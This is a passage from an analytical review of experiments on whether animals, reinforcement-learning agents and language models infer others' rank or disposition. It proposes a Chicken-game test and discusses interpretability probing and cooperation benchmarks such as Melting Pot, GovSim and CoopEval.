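The scores put all five in the right order, although the calculation never compares B with D. Paper wasps also choose correctly between items they have never seen paired, which suggests the mechanism needn't be elaborate.

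Even a simple score for each agent is a reasonable candidate for a representation of rank, because it is an intervening variable that draws on many fights and can guide many decisions. But scores can't represent a cycle. If X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, no set of three scores will predict all the results, while an agent that remembers the result for each pair can predict them.

### What baboons know about other baboons

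Baboon experiments test whether an animal knows the relative ranks of others in interactions it is not part of. Females inherit ranks close to their mothers', so whole families rank above or below one another. Baboons give fear-barks only to higher-ranking animals. In *Primate social knowledge and the origins of language*, Seyfarth and Cheney (2007) describe playing recorded calls from a hidden loudspeaker. Listeners looked towards the speaker for longer when a low-ranking female grunted and a higher-ranking one gave a fear-bark than when the ranks were reversed.

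A baboon might look up only because it has never heard those two calls in that order. The researchers therefore kept the odd sequence but added a grunt from a third female who outranked both callers. The fear-bark now made sense as a response to her, and listeners looked for less time. To explain this result, a rule about the usual order of calls would have to include the callers' relative ranks.

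In *Hierarchical Classification by Rank and Kinship in Baboons*, Bergman, Beehner and colleagues simulated two kinds of upset. In one, a female appeared to threaten a higher-ranking member of her own family. In the other, she appeared to threaten a member of a higher-ranking family, which could signal a change in the standing of everyone in both families. Seyfarth and Cheney report that listeners responded only weakly to ordinary fights and upsets within a family, but more strongly to upsets between families. Surprise alone doesn't readily explain the difference, because both kinds of upset contradicted the existing order. Nor does a large gap in rank, because the researchers could control for the distance in rank between the two females.

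The results are good evidence that these baboons know other females' ranks and families. They are not good evidence that the baboons worked out any of those ranks by transitive inference, because the animals had lived together for years and had probably heard most of the relevant pairs quarrel.

### Dominance among reinforcement-learning agents

Software agents can form a hierarchy without any of this knowledge. *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Rachum, Nakar and colleagues, 2024) studies groups of six agents playing a game called Chicken Coop. In each episode, the agents split into random pairs and play one round of Chicken, where each agent must insist or yield. The focal agent's payoff is listed first.

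| | Opponent yields | Opponent insists |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent yields** | 0, 0 | −2, 5 |
| **Agent insists** | 5, −2 | −10, −10 |

If the opponent insists with probability *h*, insisting earns 5 − 15*h* on average and yielding earns −2*h*. Insisting is better only when *h* is below 5/13, or about 0.38. So once one member of a pair insists slightly more often than the other, the other has a reason to yield, which makes insisting even more profitable for the first.

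Rachum and colleagues trained 300 groups. Each agent had its own neural network and observed only its opponent's index number. The researchers counted a pair as having a dominance relationship if one member's rate of insisting was at least 55 percentage points higher than the other's. The groups settled into 248 different hierarchies, of which only 17 contained a cycle.

The agents' hierarchies are far more orderly than chance would produce. Six agents have 15 pairs and so 32,768 possible hierarchies, of which only 720, about 2%, rank the agents in a single line from top to bottom. The agents can't have achieved this by transitive inference, because they never saw contests between other agents. A more likely explanation is that each agent used one network for all its opponents. An agent that did well by insisting against one opponent would become more willing to insist against the rest, much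 as winning a fight makes some animals more likely to win the next.

The dominance relationships weakened as the researchers replaced more of the index numbers with random ones. This shows that the agents used their opponents' identities, as any agent with a separate habit for each opponent would. A list of five instructions, such as "insist against 2" and "yield to 4", would reproduce everything a trained agent does in this game.

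The hierarchies could also persist after most of their members were replaced. Rachum and colleagues moved two trained agents into a group with four untrained ones, each of which took over the index number of an agent from the old group. After training, the median match between the newcomers' relationships with one another and those among their predecessors was 80%, compared with 50% expected by chance.

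Ordinary reward learning could produce this result without any teaching. Suppose the two trained agents had ranked third and fifth. Both yield to the newcomer in first place, who learns to insist, and both insist against the newcomer in sixth place, who learns to yield. When these two newcomers meet, the first insists and the other yields, which recreates the old relationship. The trained agents treat newcomers in first and second place identically, so which of those two ends up ranking higher is a matter of chance.

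On average, half the pairs of newcomers have a trained agent between them in the old order. If those pairs always reproduce their old relationship and the others do so half the time, the average match is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 75%. This is close enough to the reported figure that agents could have produced the experiment's results without representing anyone's rank, including their own.

### Deference between language models

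Language models can also respond to an explicit statement of rank. *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (Barkett, 2026) adapted a 1972 experiment in which people deferred more often to a partner they believed had a higher military rank. Two models separately rated how positive a film review was, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each then received its partner's credentials and rating and could revise its own rating. A model counted as deferring if it moved its rating towards its partner's by more than 0.01.

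Some pairs were two copies of GPT-4.1-nano, a small model from 2025. In others, the second model was GPT-3.5-turbo, a weaker model from 2023. The table shows the percentage of trials in which each model deferred, with about 500 trials per row.

| Second model | Titles | GPT-4.1-nano (first model) | Second model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | First senior, second junior | 24.1 | 59.2 | 35.1 |
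| GPT-4.1-nano | Equal | 42.5 | 44.1 | 1.6 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | First senior, second junior | 37.1 | 77.6 | 40.5 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Equal | 75.7 | 77.9 | 2.2 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | First junior, second senior | 77.1 | 74.1 | −3.0 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | None | 75.8 | 75.4 | −0.4 |

Titles produced a gap of 35.1 percentage points between equally capable models. The prompt called one model the team leader and the other a trainee, and explicitly stated whose judgement took precedence. In a pilot that gave only credentials and expertise, the gap was 6 points and could easily have been chance (*p* = 0.23). The models in the main test did not need to infer rank because the prompt stated it, and, as Barkett recognises, they seem to have followed an instruction about whom to believe.

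Barkett also concludes that capability matters more than status. With equal titles, the second model deferred in 44.1% of trials when it was as capable as its partner and in 77.9% when it was weaker, a rise of 33.8 points. The corresponding rise from giving the second model a junior title was 15.2 points.

The higher deference rate doesn't show that the weaker model recognised a superior. The comparison switches the model being measured from GPT-4.1-nano to GPT-3.5-turbo, which may simply be more willing to revise its ratings. With equal titles, the stronger model deferred almost as often, at 75.7%, so there was hardly any hierarchy to explain. In the pairs without titles, each model had only a single rating from which to judge its partner's capability.

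Ties may account for part of the rise. Two copies of the same model probably give identical first ratings more often than two different models do, and neither can defer when they already agree. If the copies agreed in 30% of trials and the mixed pairs never did, excluding the ties would raise GPT-4.1-nano's rate from 42.5% to 61%. That would remove more than half the difference between 42.5% and 75.7%.

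In the mixed pairs, GPT-3.5-turbo deferred in 74% to 78% of trials whatever its title, so it largely ignored titles. GPT-4.1-nano deferred much less when told it was senior, but being told it was junior made little difference in these pairs. These two patterns explain the results more simply than a contest between status and capability does. Neither model is close to current systems, and each trial was a single exchange, so rank had no chance to develop.

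*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gives one agent power over the others. It tests six frontier models in a public goods game, where each player can contribute to a pot that benefits everybody, and adds managers, elections and private messages. Grok's cooperation rate rose from 16% to 100% once a manager could punish it. When all the agents came from the same model family, the first elected manager stayed in power indefinitely.

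Grok's change is a sensible response to a new payoff, and an agent could make it without any idea of who ranks above whom. The long-serving managers are more interesting, but agents might re-elect the incumbent because that is the easiest rule to follow. To find out whether an agent has inferred a rank, a tester has to remove the title and the power to punish, so that other agents' behaviour is the only evidence.

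### A test for inferred rank

The game of Chicken is a good basis for such a test, and *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) already uses it with language models. The tester writes six partner programs with neutral names and ranks them A to F from top to bottom. The focal agent ranks between C and D, but the tester doesn't tell it this.

The focal agent first plays several rounds against C, which always insists, and D, which always yields. It then watches A beat B, B beat C, D beat E, and E beat F, each the same number of times and in shuffled order. Finally, it plays B and E for the first time.

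B and E have identical records, since each has beaten one opponent and lost to another. But B beats C, which beats the focal agent, so the focal agent should yield to B. E loses to D, which yields to the focal agent, so the focal agent should insist against E. The focal agent cannot tell B from E using its own games alone or the games it watched alone, because it is the link between the two sets of results.

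The payoffs need one change, which is to raise the collision payoff from −10 to −7. At −10, an agent that has no idea what its opponent will do should yield, so ignorance would look like deference. At −7, insisting is better exactly when the opponent is less than 50% likely to insist. Yielding to B and insisting against E then earns −2 + 5 = 3. Yielding to both or insisting against both earns −2, and insisting against B while yielding to E earns −7.

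The tester repeats the test with misleading cues. In one version, E has the title "senior coordinator" and B is a "trainee". In another, neither has a title, but E has done much better than B on an unrelated sorting task. Titles and skill often predict who will yield, so a sensible agent may use them. The focal agent should therefore practise first with other partners whose titles and skills don't predict whether they yield.

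| Explanation of the agent's behaviour | No titles, equal skill | E has the senior title | E is more skilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infers rank from contests | Yields to B, insists against E | Yields to B, insists against E | Yields to B, insists against E |
| Follows titles | Treats both alike | Yields to E, insists against B | Treats both alike |
| Defers to competence | Treats both alike | Treats both alike | Yields to E, insists against B |
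| Is generally agreeable | Yields to both | Yields to both | Yields to both |
| Uses only its own rewards, or counts wins | Treats both alike | Treats both alike | Treats both alike |

A real agent may mix these, so the useful score is how often it yields to B minus how often it yields to E. A general tendency to yield raises both rates and largely cancels out, unless the agent yields so often that no difference can appear. The tester should also swap the names between runs and include a control in which the focal agent is told the full order, including its own place. If the agent still chooses badly in that control, it has trouble with the game, regardless of what it has inferred.

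An associative learner could pass this version because B has appeared with C, which the focal agent has learned to fear, and E has appeared with D, which it has learned to beat. To rule this out, the tester can add G, which loses to C and beats another stranger. B and G have then both appeared with C and have the same win-loss record. An agent relying on association should treat them alike, whereas one that has inferred rank should be more confident that B will insist than that G will, because the results don't show whether G outranks the focal agent.

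For reinforcement-learning agents, the tester should train across many groups and shuffle the index numbers each time, so that no number has a fixed rank. The networks also need other agents' contests as input. Rachum and colleagues' agents would treat B and E alike, since they can't learn anything about two strangers from their index numbers.

An agent that passes has inferred an order, but it might also be able to order six parcels by weight. To check whether it tracks what others know about rank, the tester can program a newcomer that watches the same contests and yields to B because it has seen B win. While the newcomer is away, B loses repeatedly to F. The tester then asks the focal agent what the newcomer will do when it returns and meets B. An agent that considers only the latest results will predict that the newcomer will stop yielding to B, while one that tracks what the newcomer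 knows will predict that it will still yield.

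## Looking for the model of the other agent inside the system

A complementary rule can predict the same behaviour as an inferred state in any game, however carefully designed, but the two explanations can still differ inside the system. An agent that has worked out that its partner reciprocates should contain an intervening variable that represents this, while an agent with a list of separate rules should not. Unlike a researcher studying chimpanzees, a tester with access to the agent's internals can look for this variable and change it while keeping every cue the same.

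*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2025) argues that looking inside language models is the right way to study what they believe. Paying people for accurate forecasts gives them a reason to report their beliefs honestly, but it isn't clear that money would have the same effect on a model. But researchers can inspect and edit everything an open model computes, and restart it with no memory of earlier trials. Companies rarely give outsiders this access to their strongest models, so most of the evidence comes from smaller or older ones.

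### Probes, ablation and steering

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. A series of layers then revises these lists, partly by copying in information from earlier tokens. The numbers the layers compute are called the model's activations.

A probe is a small separate program that predicts something from the activations. The tester records activations from many games, trains the probe to predict each partner's type from them, and checks it on new games. Most probes compute a weighted sum of the activations, and the weights define a direction in the space of possible activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the partner's type, but the probe may have done the inference itself. To check, the tester can train the same kind of probe on the raw history of moves. If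 this second probe predicts equally well, the model may only be storing the moves.

Ablation removes something and checks what changes. To remove a direction *d* of length 1 from the activations *h*, the tester computes

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *d*)*d*

If *h* is (3, 4) and *d* is (1, 0), removing the component of *h* along *d* leaves (0, 4). Steering instead adds a multiple of the direction to the activations, *h*′ = *h* + *αd*, where *α* sets the strength. A tester can also copy activations from one run of the model into another.

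### What would count as a model of the partner

Suppose again that a partner is equally likely to be a reciprocator or a random player. After the focal agent has played D, C, D, C, the probability of a reciprocator is 0.91, and after the matched history C, D, D, C it is 0.11. An internal model of the partner should meet three requirements:

1. It is readable. A probe trained on other games gives a higher value after the first history than after the second.
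2. It changes with the evidence. The value rises as the partner copies more moves, and returns to 0.5 if the operator replaces the partner with one drawn afresh.
3. Changing it alters the action. If the tester raises the value after the second history, the agent plays as it would with a reciprocator.

Steering might meet the last requirement just by making the agent more inclined to cooperate with anyone. The tester can check for this by announcing that the next round is the final one. Defection is then the best response to either partner, so raising the estimate should change a score-maximising agent's prediction but not its action.

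Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for a belief-like representation: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. All four come in degrees. Uniformity, which requires the same representation across different topics, is useful here. A state that encodes "reciprocator" in the prisoner's dilemma should also encode it when the two agents share a server.

### Reading an estimate after each sentence

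*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* tracks how a model represents its opponent as it reasons. The model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, writes out its reasoning before each move. It played 250 prisoner's dilemma games, 50 against each of five opponents. The prompt stated the usual payoffs, the 70% chance of another round, and the history of the last ten rounds.

The researchers cut off the reasoning after each sentence and added a multiple-choice question asking either which of the five types the opponent was or whether to cooperate or defect. They recorded the probability the model assigned to each answer. This method is closer to asking the model than to probing its activations. The question may prompt a judgement the model wouldn't otherwise have made, especially since it offers a list of types that the game prompt leaves out.

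| Opponent | Identified before reasoning | Identified after reasoning | Probability of best action before | Probability of best action after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 2% | 88% | 0.27 | 0.83 |
| Always defect | 91% | 96% | 0.34 | 0.94 |
| Random | 0% | 26% | 0.32 | 0.87 |
| Grim trigger | 10% | 21% | 0.41 | 0.88 |
| Tit-for-tat | 49% | 51% | 0.71 | 0.35 |

The model identified the random player only 26% of the time, when guessing would give 20%, yet it gave the best action a probability of 0.87. It tended to defect when unsure, which is the best response to a random player, so it played well without a correct model of its opponent. The high score against grim trigger is probably misleading too. Once the model has defected, further defection is the best response, so the model scores well in a situation it created by mistake.

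Against tit-for-tat, reasoning made play worse. In 94.6% of the rounds that ended with the wrong identification, the model had given the right one earlier in the same reasoning. In one example, its probability for tit-for-tat stayed near 1 from about sentence 50 to sentence 67, where the model reconsidered an old defection. By sentence 75, the probability for tit-for-tat was close to zero and the probability of defecting had begun to rise.

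The 94.6% figure is less damning than it sounds. The model's answers fluctuated a lot, and it named tit-for-tat in about half of all rounds before it had written anything, so it could easily be right at some point. The wrong answer was also sometimes reasonable. After ten rounds of mutual defection, the visible history fits tit-for-tat, grim trigger and constant defection about equally well, so an ideal observer would give each a probability of about a third. The model could have identified tit-for-tat by cooperating once and seeing whether the opponent copied it. Instead, its average probability of defecting rose from 0.55 in the first ten rounds to 0.73 in the last ten.

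### Why coming first is not enough

The model's answer about its opponent usually reached its final value before its answer about the move. The answer about the opponent did so at a median of 29% of the way through the reasoning against constant defectors and 88% against tit-for-tat, compared with 98% for the answer about the move. For every opponent, changes in the answer about the opponent also helped to predict later changes in the answer about the move more than the reverse, although the gap was small for grim trigger (0.032 in standardised units, compared with 0.168 for constant cooperators).

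The model could identify its opponent's strategy before deciding what to do without the identification contributing to the decision. For example, the model might reread the history and write that its opponent has cooperated in every round. That sentence could immediately raise the probability of "always cooperates" and separately start a payoff calculation that leads to defection twenty sentences later. The order may also be a writing habit, since the model typically reviews the history and discusses the opponent before it compares payoffs.

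The correlation between correct identification and good play has a similar problem. A clear history makes it easier both to identify the opponent and to choose a good move directly.

Deleting sentences gives better evidence of cause and effect. In one round against an opponent that always cooperated, removing the sentence in which the model first noticed this pattern changed its predictions for later sentences about the opponent. But a sentence contains more than an estimate of the opponent, and this test measured the effect on later text, not on the final move.

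The researchers also examined the activations with a Jacobian lens, which estimates which words the current activations make the model more likely to write. In a game against tit-for-tat, "exploit" appeared in the lens 605 tokens before the model wrote it. Words about punishment appeared in 70.4% of the segments of an average round against tit-for-tat and 68.4% against grim trigger. The figure was highest, at 74.2%, against the random player, which never punishes. The lens may have picked up a concern with punishment, but it didn't accurately show whether the opponent retaliates. The study leaves editing the activations to future work, so it doesn't test whether an internal estimate of the opponent causes the model's move.

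### Editing beliefs in stories

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, had already edited activations, using stories rather than games. In one story, Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker swaps it for almond milk, with or without her seeing. Zhu and colleagues trained probes on the attention heads of Mistral-7B, which copy information between tokens. Probes on many heads detected whether a statement about the milk was true, but only those on a small group of heads in the middle layers detected whether Noor would believe it, with an accuracy above 80%.

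They then steered Mistral-7B and another small model, DeepSeek-7B, along the direction for "Noor believes this, but it is false". The table gives the percentage of questions about a character's belief that each model answered correctly. The last column counts a story only if the model was right in both versions.

| Model and edit | Character saw the change | Character missed it | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
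| Mistral-7B, no edit | 95 | 33 | 31 |
| Mistral-7B, random direction | 97 | 33 | 32 |
| Mistral-7B, belief direction | 85 | 66 | 58 |
| DeepSeek-7B, no edit | 73 | 47 | 37 |
| DeepSeek-7B, random direction | 72 | 49 | 40 |
| DeepSeek-7B, belief direction | 63 | 74 | 38 |

For Mistral, this is good evidence that the direction matters, because pushing in a random direction did almost nothing. The evidence for DeepSeek is weaker. It improved when the character was mistaken and got worse when she wasn't, as it would if the edit pushed every answer towards "she is mistaken". The directions also helped a little on another task, raising Mistral's accuracy at predicting what a mistaken character would do from 30% to 40%, compared with 31% for a random direction.

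Later work confirmed that language models contain readable information about other people's beliefs. Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues tested twelve Pythia and Llama-2 models in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (2024; final version 2025). When they shuffled the labels, their probes did no better than chance, so the probes hadn't succeeded merely by having thousands of adjustable weights. Probe accuracy rose with model size and further training. But changes to the prompt that kept its meaning could make others' beliefs harder to read, which is a problem for using one probe across many games.

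In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) worked out how larger models, including Llama-3-70B, find the answer. They used two stories about characters filling containers with drinks. The right answer was "coffee" in the first story and "tea" in the second. When they copied activations at a late layer from the second story into the first, the model answered "tea". When they did the same at a somewhat earlier layer, it answered "beer", which was wrong in both stories.

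The earlier layer evidently held a pointer to the first drink mentioned, and the model followed it to the first drink in the story it was processing. The model sets up such pointers by linking a character, an object and the object's contents, much as registration links an agent, an object and a place. Prakash and colleagues used only questions the model had answered correctly, so their results show how it succeeds but don't measure how reliably it does so.

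*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) complicates the idea that a model stores beliefs as such. The researchers gave models sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." and found one component that holds a colour and another that selects between Anna's belief and reality when the model answers. Edits to the first component that changed answers about belief changed answers about reality almost as much. Removing the belief selector from OLMo-2-7B cut its accuracy on Anna's belief from 95.6% to zero, while removing a random component of the same size had almost no effect.

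Yet in one of their models, a probe on the colour word classified with perfect accuracy whether the word belonged to the belief or to reality. A tester who relied on that result alone would have looked for the distinction in the wrong place.

The same models also responded to evidence. When Steele and colleagues changed which of two painters an observer had seen, Qwen2.5-7B changed its answer about the observer's belief in 99% of cases. So for simple stories, there is now evidence that a model's representation of another agent's belief can be read from its internals, responds to evidence, and affects its answer. But the models only had to complete a sentence, and did not have to choose a move that would affect their own payoff.

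### Editing beliefs in games

Sobotka and colleagues come closest to meeting all three requirements in a game. They probed the activations of Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B just before each model chose its move. The probes' estimates of how often the opponent played each action were more accurate than the models' own answers when asked. But a probe trained on the raw history did nearly as well, so the activations may have contained little more than a count of past moves.

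The evidence is better for the opponent's type, which the raw history predicted only at close to chance. In the easiest version, probes on the larger models were more than 75% accurate at identifying which of two described types the model faced. Accuracy fell below 65% when the opponent had a different strategy for each of two kinds of round.

Early in a game, the estimates changed with the evidence roughly as Bayes' rule requires. By round 10, the changes were too small, and their correlation with the correct changes had fallen to less than half its initial value. An agent with this weakness would be slow to notice if a partner turned hostile late in a long relationship.

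Steering the activations towards a different opponent strategy had a modest effect, moving the models' play in the expected direction in around 70% of trials, against 50% by chance. In a poker game, the effect on gpt-oss was about chance level. In the repeated games, the best response to the probe's estimate would have earned more than the model's own play about 95% of the time. The models may have had good estimates and used them badly, or their choices may have depended on a more complex state that the probe only partly captured. Giving GPT-5.4 its opponent's true belief in the prompt improved its moves far more clearly, but, as Xie and colleagues note, that doesn't edit the model's internal state.

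Sobotka and colleagues steered single decisions. Over a whole game, an edited move changes the partner's reply, and so the history behind every later decision. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, therefore replayed entire prisoner's dilemma games with the edit applied. Their agents, copies of Qwen 2.5 7B or Falcon 3 7B, exchanged a one-sentence message before each move. The researchers found a direction that separated messages about mutual benefit from selfish ones, and balanced the examples so the direction wouldn't just encode the partner's last move. Removing this direction whenever an agent chose a move made the agents switch between cooperation and defection more often.

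That direction encodes the content of a message rather than the kind of partner that sent it. A tester could use the same method to compare reciprocators with random players after matched histories, then remove the resulting direction for a whole game. If the agent uses an estimate of its partner's disposition, it should then treat the two kinds of partner alike.

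## Existing benchmarks for cooperation and defection

Most benchmarks for cooperation record only behaviour, such as what agents earn or how often they cooperate, and don't measure what, if anything, the agents represent about one another. How much such a score can reveal about theory of mind depends on what earns points, whether the agent has met its partners before, and whether a behaviour rule could score as well. Familiarity matters because an agent that trained with its partners may have learned a good response to each of them without inferring anything.

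### Melting Pot

Melting Pot, a suite of games from DeepMind, is the most thorough attempt to test trained agents with strangers. Researchers can train a group of agents in one of its game worlds for as long as they like, then put the group into test scenarios with bots from a "background population" that the agents have never met. In some scenarios the trained agents outnumber the bots, and in others one or a few of them join a larger group of bots. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes more than 50 worlds and 250 scenarios. The score is the trained agents' average reward, rescaled so that 0 is usually the score of a random agent and 1 that of an agent trained on the test scenario itself.

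Several of the worlds are matrix games that players act out by walking around. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player collects green resources to cooperate and red ones to defect, then fires a beam at another player to settle the round. The payoffs are the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0, but players can mix the two moves. Each player starts with one resource of each colour, so a player that picks up four green ones holds five green and one red, and cooperates with a weight of 5/6. If its partner has picked up four red ones, the first player earns 0.69 and the partner 4.03. An agent that watches what its partner is collecting can sometimes predict a defection.

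The two-player version has ten scenarios. The bots include unconditional cooperators and defectors, grim trigger, a version of grim trigger that tolerates one defection, and tit-for-tat with and without random defections. One bot cooperates for a while and then switches to defecting. Two others defect until the focal agent punishes them, then reciprocate. This pool of partners is close to what a test of dispositions needs, and it includes a partner switch.

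Unfortunately, one cautious rule does well against nearly all of them. Agapiou and colleagues recommend cooperating first and retaliating in most of these scenarios, and name tit-for-tat as a good strategy against the bot that switches. They also warn that testing whether a partner can be exploited might provoke a grim trigger. Strict tit-for-tat could get stuck in mutual defection with a bot that needs punishing, if the bot begins its own tit-for-tat by copying the punishment. A rule that occasionally forgives escapes this loop, still without knowing what the partner is like.

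The suite's version of Chicken is harder for simple rules, though at least one still works well. Insisting earns 5 against a partner that yields and 0 against one that insists, while yielding earns 3 against a partner that yields and 2 against one that insists. In one scenario, the bot either always insists or always yields. If both kinds are equally likely, an agent averages 2.5 a round by always insisting, 2.5 by always yielding, and 3.5 by working out which bot it has met. The rule "do the opposite of what your partner did last time" also averages 3.5 in every round after the first.

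The rescaled scores can also be misleading. In Coins, where taking some coins deducts points from the other player, random play scores so low that every trained agent looks successful by comparison. But Agapiou and colleagues watched the agents play and found that none had learned to cooperate.

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), which introduced the suite, suggested that its problems seem to require agents that understand trust, generosity and forgiveness. A 2023 contest gives reason to doubt this, because hard-coded and rule-based programs were among the successful entries. The contest used four of the worlds and 51 held-out scenarios. Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024) report in *Melting Pot Contest* that 8 of the 23 teams in the final evaluation beat the best earlier baseline.

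*Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reanalyses the results and notes that the winner had hard-coded a policy for these particular worlds. The top entries were also more likely to score well in scenarios that required no cooperative abilities, and some lower-scoring entries seemed to have more of those abilities. This last finding is less certain than the winner's hard-coding because it depends on labels for which abilities each scenario requires, and Tešić and colleagues think those labels need improving.

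The contest's partners were only partly unfamiliar, because the organisers gave entrants a set of public scenarios and drew the held-out ones from the same classes. A programmer who knows that a world contains grim reciprocators can write a rule for them without having seen the particular bots in the final.

### Hanabi, Overcooked and SymmToM

In the card game Hanabi, players hold their cards facing outwards, so each sees everyone's cards but their own. They give each other a limited number of hints and try to play the cards of each of five colours in order, for a shared score of up to 25. Nolan Bard and colleagues proposed the game as a challenge for AI in 2020. It is relevant to theory of mind because a good player considers why its partner chose one hint over another.

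Hanabi players who have agreed on a code for hints don't need to work out why a partner gave one. Hand-written programs that use hints as a numerical code come close to the maximum score when they play with copies of themselves. Agents that learn the game together can also do very well, but then fail with a partner from a separate training run that learned different conventions. A Hanabi score is therefore little evidence of theory of mind unless the partners are unfamiliar with each other, and even then a low score may only show that they use different conventions. The game also can't test whether an agent detects defection, because no player gains by defecting.

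The same limit applies to Overcooked, the cooking game in which teams did better when agents inferred one another's tasks. Teams are usually scored on the value of the dishes they serve in a fixed time. Micah Carroll and colleagues found in 2019 that agents trained with copies of themselves did much worse when they cooked with people. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) notes that Melting Pot includes the game under the name Collaborative Cooking. The baseline agents of Agapiou and colleagues scored close to random in it when they played with unfamiliar partners. In one scenario, random play beat every trained agent because the trained agents got in the way of the competent bots.

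*Symmetric Machine Theory of Mind* (Sclar, Neubig and Bisk, 2022) introduces SymmToM, a game built around what other agents know. Three or four agents move around a grid, trying to collect every piece of information. Each turn, an agent can move one cell and say one thing it knows, which only its immediate neighbours hear. Everyone can see the whole grid, so an agent may see two others meet without hearing what they said. An agent earns a point for each new piece it hears and for each listener who learns something from it. When it knows everything, it can visit its own "recharge base" for a large bonus, but then forgets what it learned from others.

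An "oracle" agent, which received every agent's true knowledge as an input, earned 127% more on average than a network with no memory. That figure overstates the value of knowing what others know, because the oracle's input also included its own knowledge, which the network without memory couldn't retain. Adding memory alone raised rewards by about 60%.

A fixed routine did better than the oracle by an average of 92% whenever there were more pieces of information than agents. Agents following it walk to the centre of the grid, take turns reciting everything they know, leave for the recharge base once they know everything, and come back. They never consider what anyone else knows. The bonus, worth 36 points with four agents and 12 pieces of information, helps to explain their success because an agent needs to track only its own knowledge to collect it.

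Two of the secondary measures are closer to a test of theory of mind. Sclar and colleagues counted how often an agent told its neighbours something they all already knew when it could have told at least one of them something new. They also ran tests in which they controlled the other agents. In one, the tested agent had to guess whether two agents out of earshot had shared a piece of information, and choose its route accordingly. The trained networks generally failed this test, and they also failed one on what they had heard themselves. Yet they passed about 75% of trials in a test that required second-order reasoning and was expected to be harder. Sclar and colleagues suspect that a moving agent in that test gave the network useful feedback. If so, the tests' difficulty depended more on how the scenes were set up than on the depth of reasoning required. In the main game, the agents also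 played with partners they had trained with.

### GovSim and the Concordia contest

GovSim, which Giorgio Piatti and colleagues released in 2024, gives five language-model agents a shared resource, such as a lake of fish. Each month the agents decide how much to catch and then discuss it. The remaining stock doubles, up to 100 tonnes, but the lake collapses if the stock falls below 5 tonnes. The main score is how long the resource lasts, up to a year. With the best models of the time, it lasted the full year in fewer than 54% of runs. Groups did better when the prompt made each agent consider what would happen if everybody acted as it did.

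Survival is a poor measure of whether an agent notices greed in others. If five agents all follow the rule "take a tenth of the fish", they leave half the stock each month and it doubles back to 100 tonnes, without any agent needing to know anything about the others. If one agent instead takes 30 tonnes a month while the other four keep to the rule, the stock recovers to 60 tonnes after the first month and only 12 after the second, and the greedy agent can empty the lake in the third. Even if the other four identify it immediately, the lake still collapses unless they can persuade or punish it, and they get the same score as four agents that noticed nothing. In the standard set-up, all five agents also run on the same model, so they are not really strangers to each other.

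In the 2024 Concordia contest, teams wrote code for agents without knowing the final scenarios or the partners their agents would meet in them. The agents took part in five kinds of story: haggling over fruit, choosing a pub with friends, going on strike, forming an alliance between villages, and competing in a reality show with rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, Chicken and Stag Hunt. Every team had to use Gemma 2, a language model with 9 billion parameters, so the contest compared the code around the model.

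*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 25 entries averaged 0.426, normalised between the lowest and highest possible scores. Only five did significantly better than the organisers' "rational agent" baseline. Scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour each lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points.

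The partners included naive altruists, stubborn players and conditional cooperators, and a few scenarios offered no real chance to cooperate. An agent could have gained an advantage by telling these cases apart, but also by always looking for the cooperative option, since most scenarios rewarded cooperation by design. Persuasion was the ability that best separated the top entries from the baseline, and an agent can persuade a partner without first working out what kind of partner it is.

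Smith and colleagues also report that several teams scored much higher on the practice scenarios than in the final, and that the model sometimes produced irrelevant text. The average of 0.426 therefore reflects overfitting and the failings of a small model from 2024 as well as social skill, so it does not indicate what current models can do.

### CoopEval and the cooperation rate

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of giving newer language models an incentive to cooperate. Six models played four social dilemmas: the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game, and the traveller's dilemma, in which two players each name a price and whoever names the lower price wins a bonus. Every model was prompted to maximise its own points.

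When they played each game once, the recent models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3-30B and Gemini 3 Flash consistently defected, in most cases 100% of the time. Only GPT-4o, from 2024, cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it contributed in about a fifth of cases.

Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* relates the finding to two results from 2025. Li and Shirado found that models optimised for stronger reasoning cooperated less in social dilemmas, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found that reasoning models became free-riders in repeated public goods games. *CoopEval* adds that models without reasoning also defect. Gemini 3 Flash defected whether its reasoning was on or off, so reasoning before a move can't be the whole cause. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train even their non-reasoning models on text in which other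 models reason step by step.

None of this shows that recent models are bad at recognising a cooperative partner, since defection is the best response to any partner in a single prisoner's dilemma. The first player in the trust game is in a more informative position. With *CoopEval*'s payoffs, trusting earns that player 10 if the partner cooperates and 0 otherwise, while refusing earns 6 or 4. If the partner cooperates with probability *p*, trusting is better when

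10*p* > 6*p* + 4(1 − *p*)

which holds when *p* is above 0.5. But the second player always earns more by defecting, and the recent models did defect in that role. A first player that refused to trust them had predicted them correctly.

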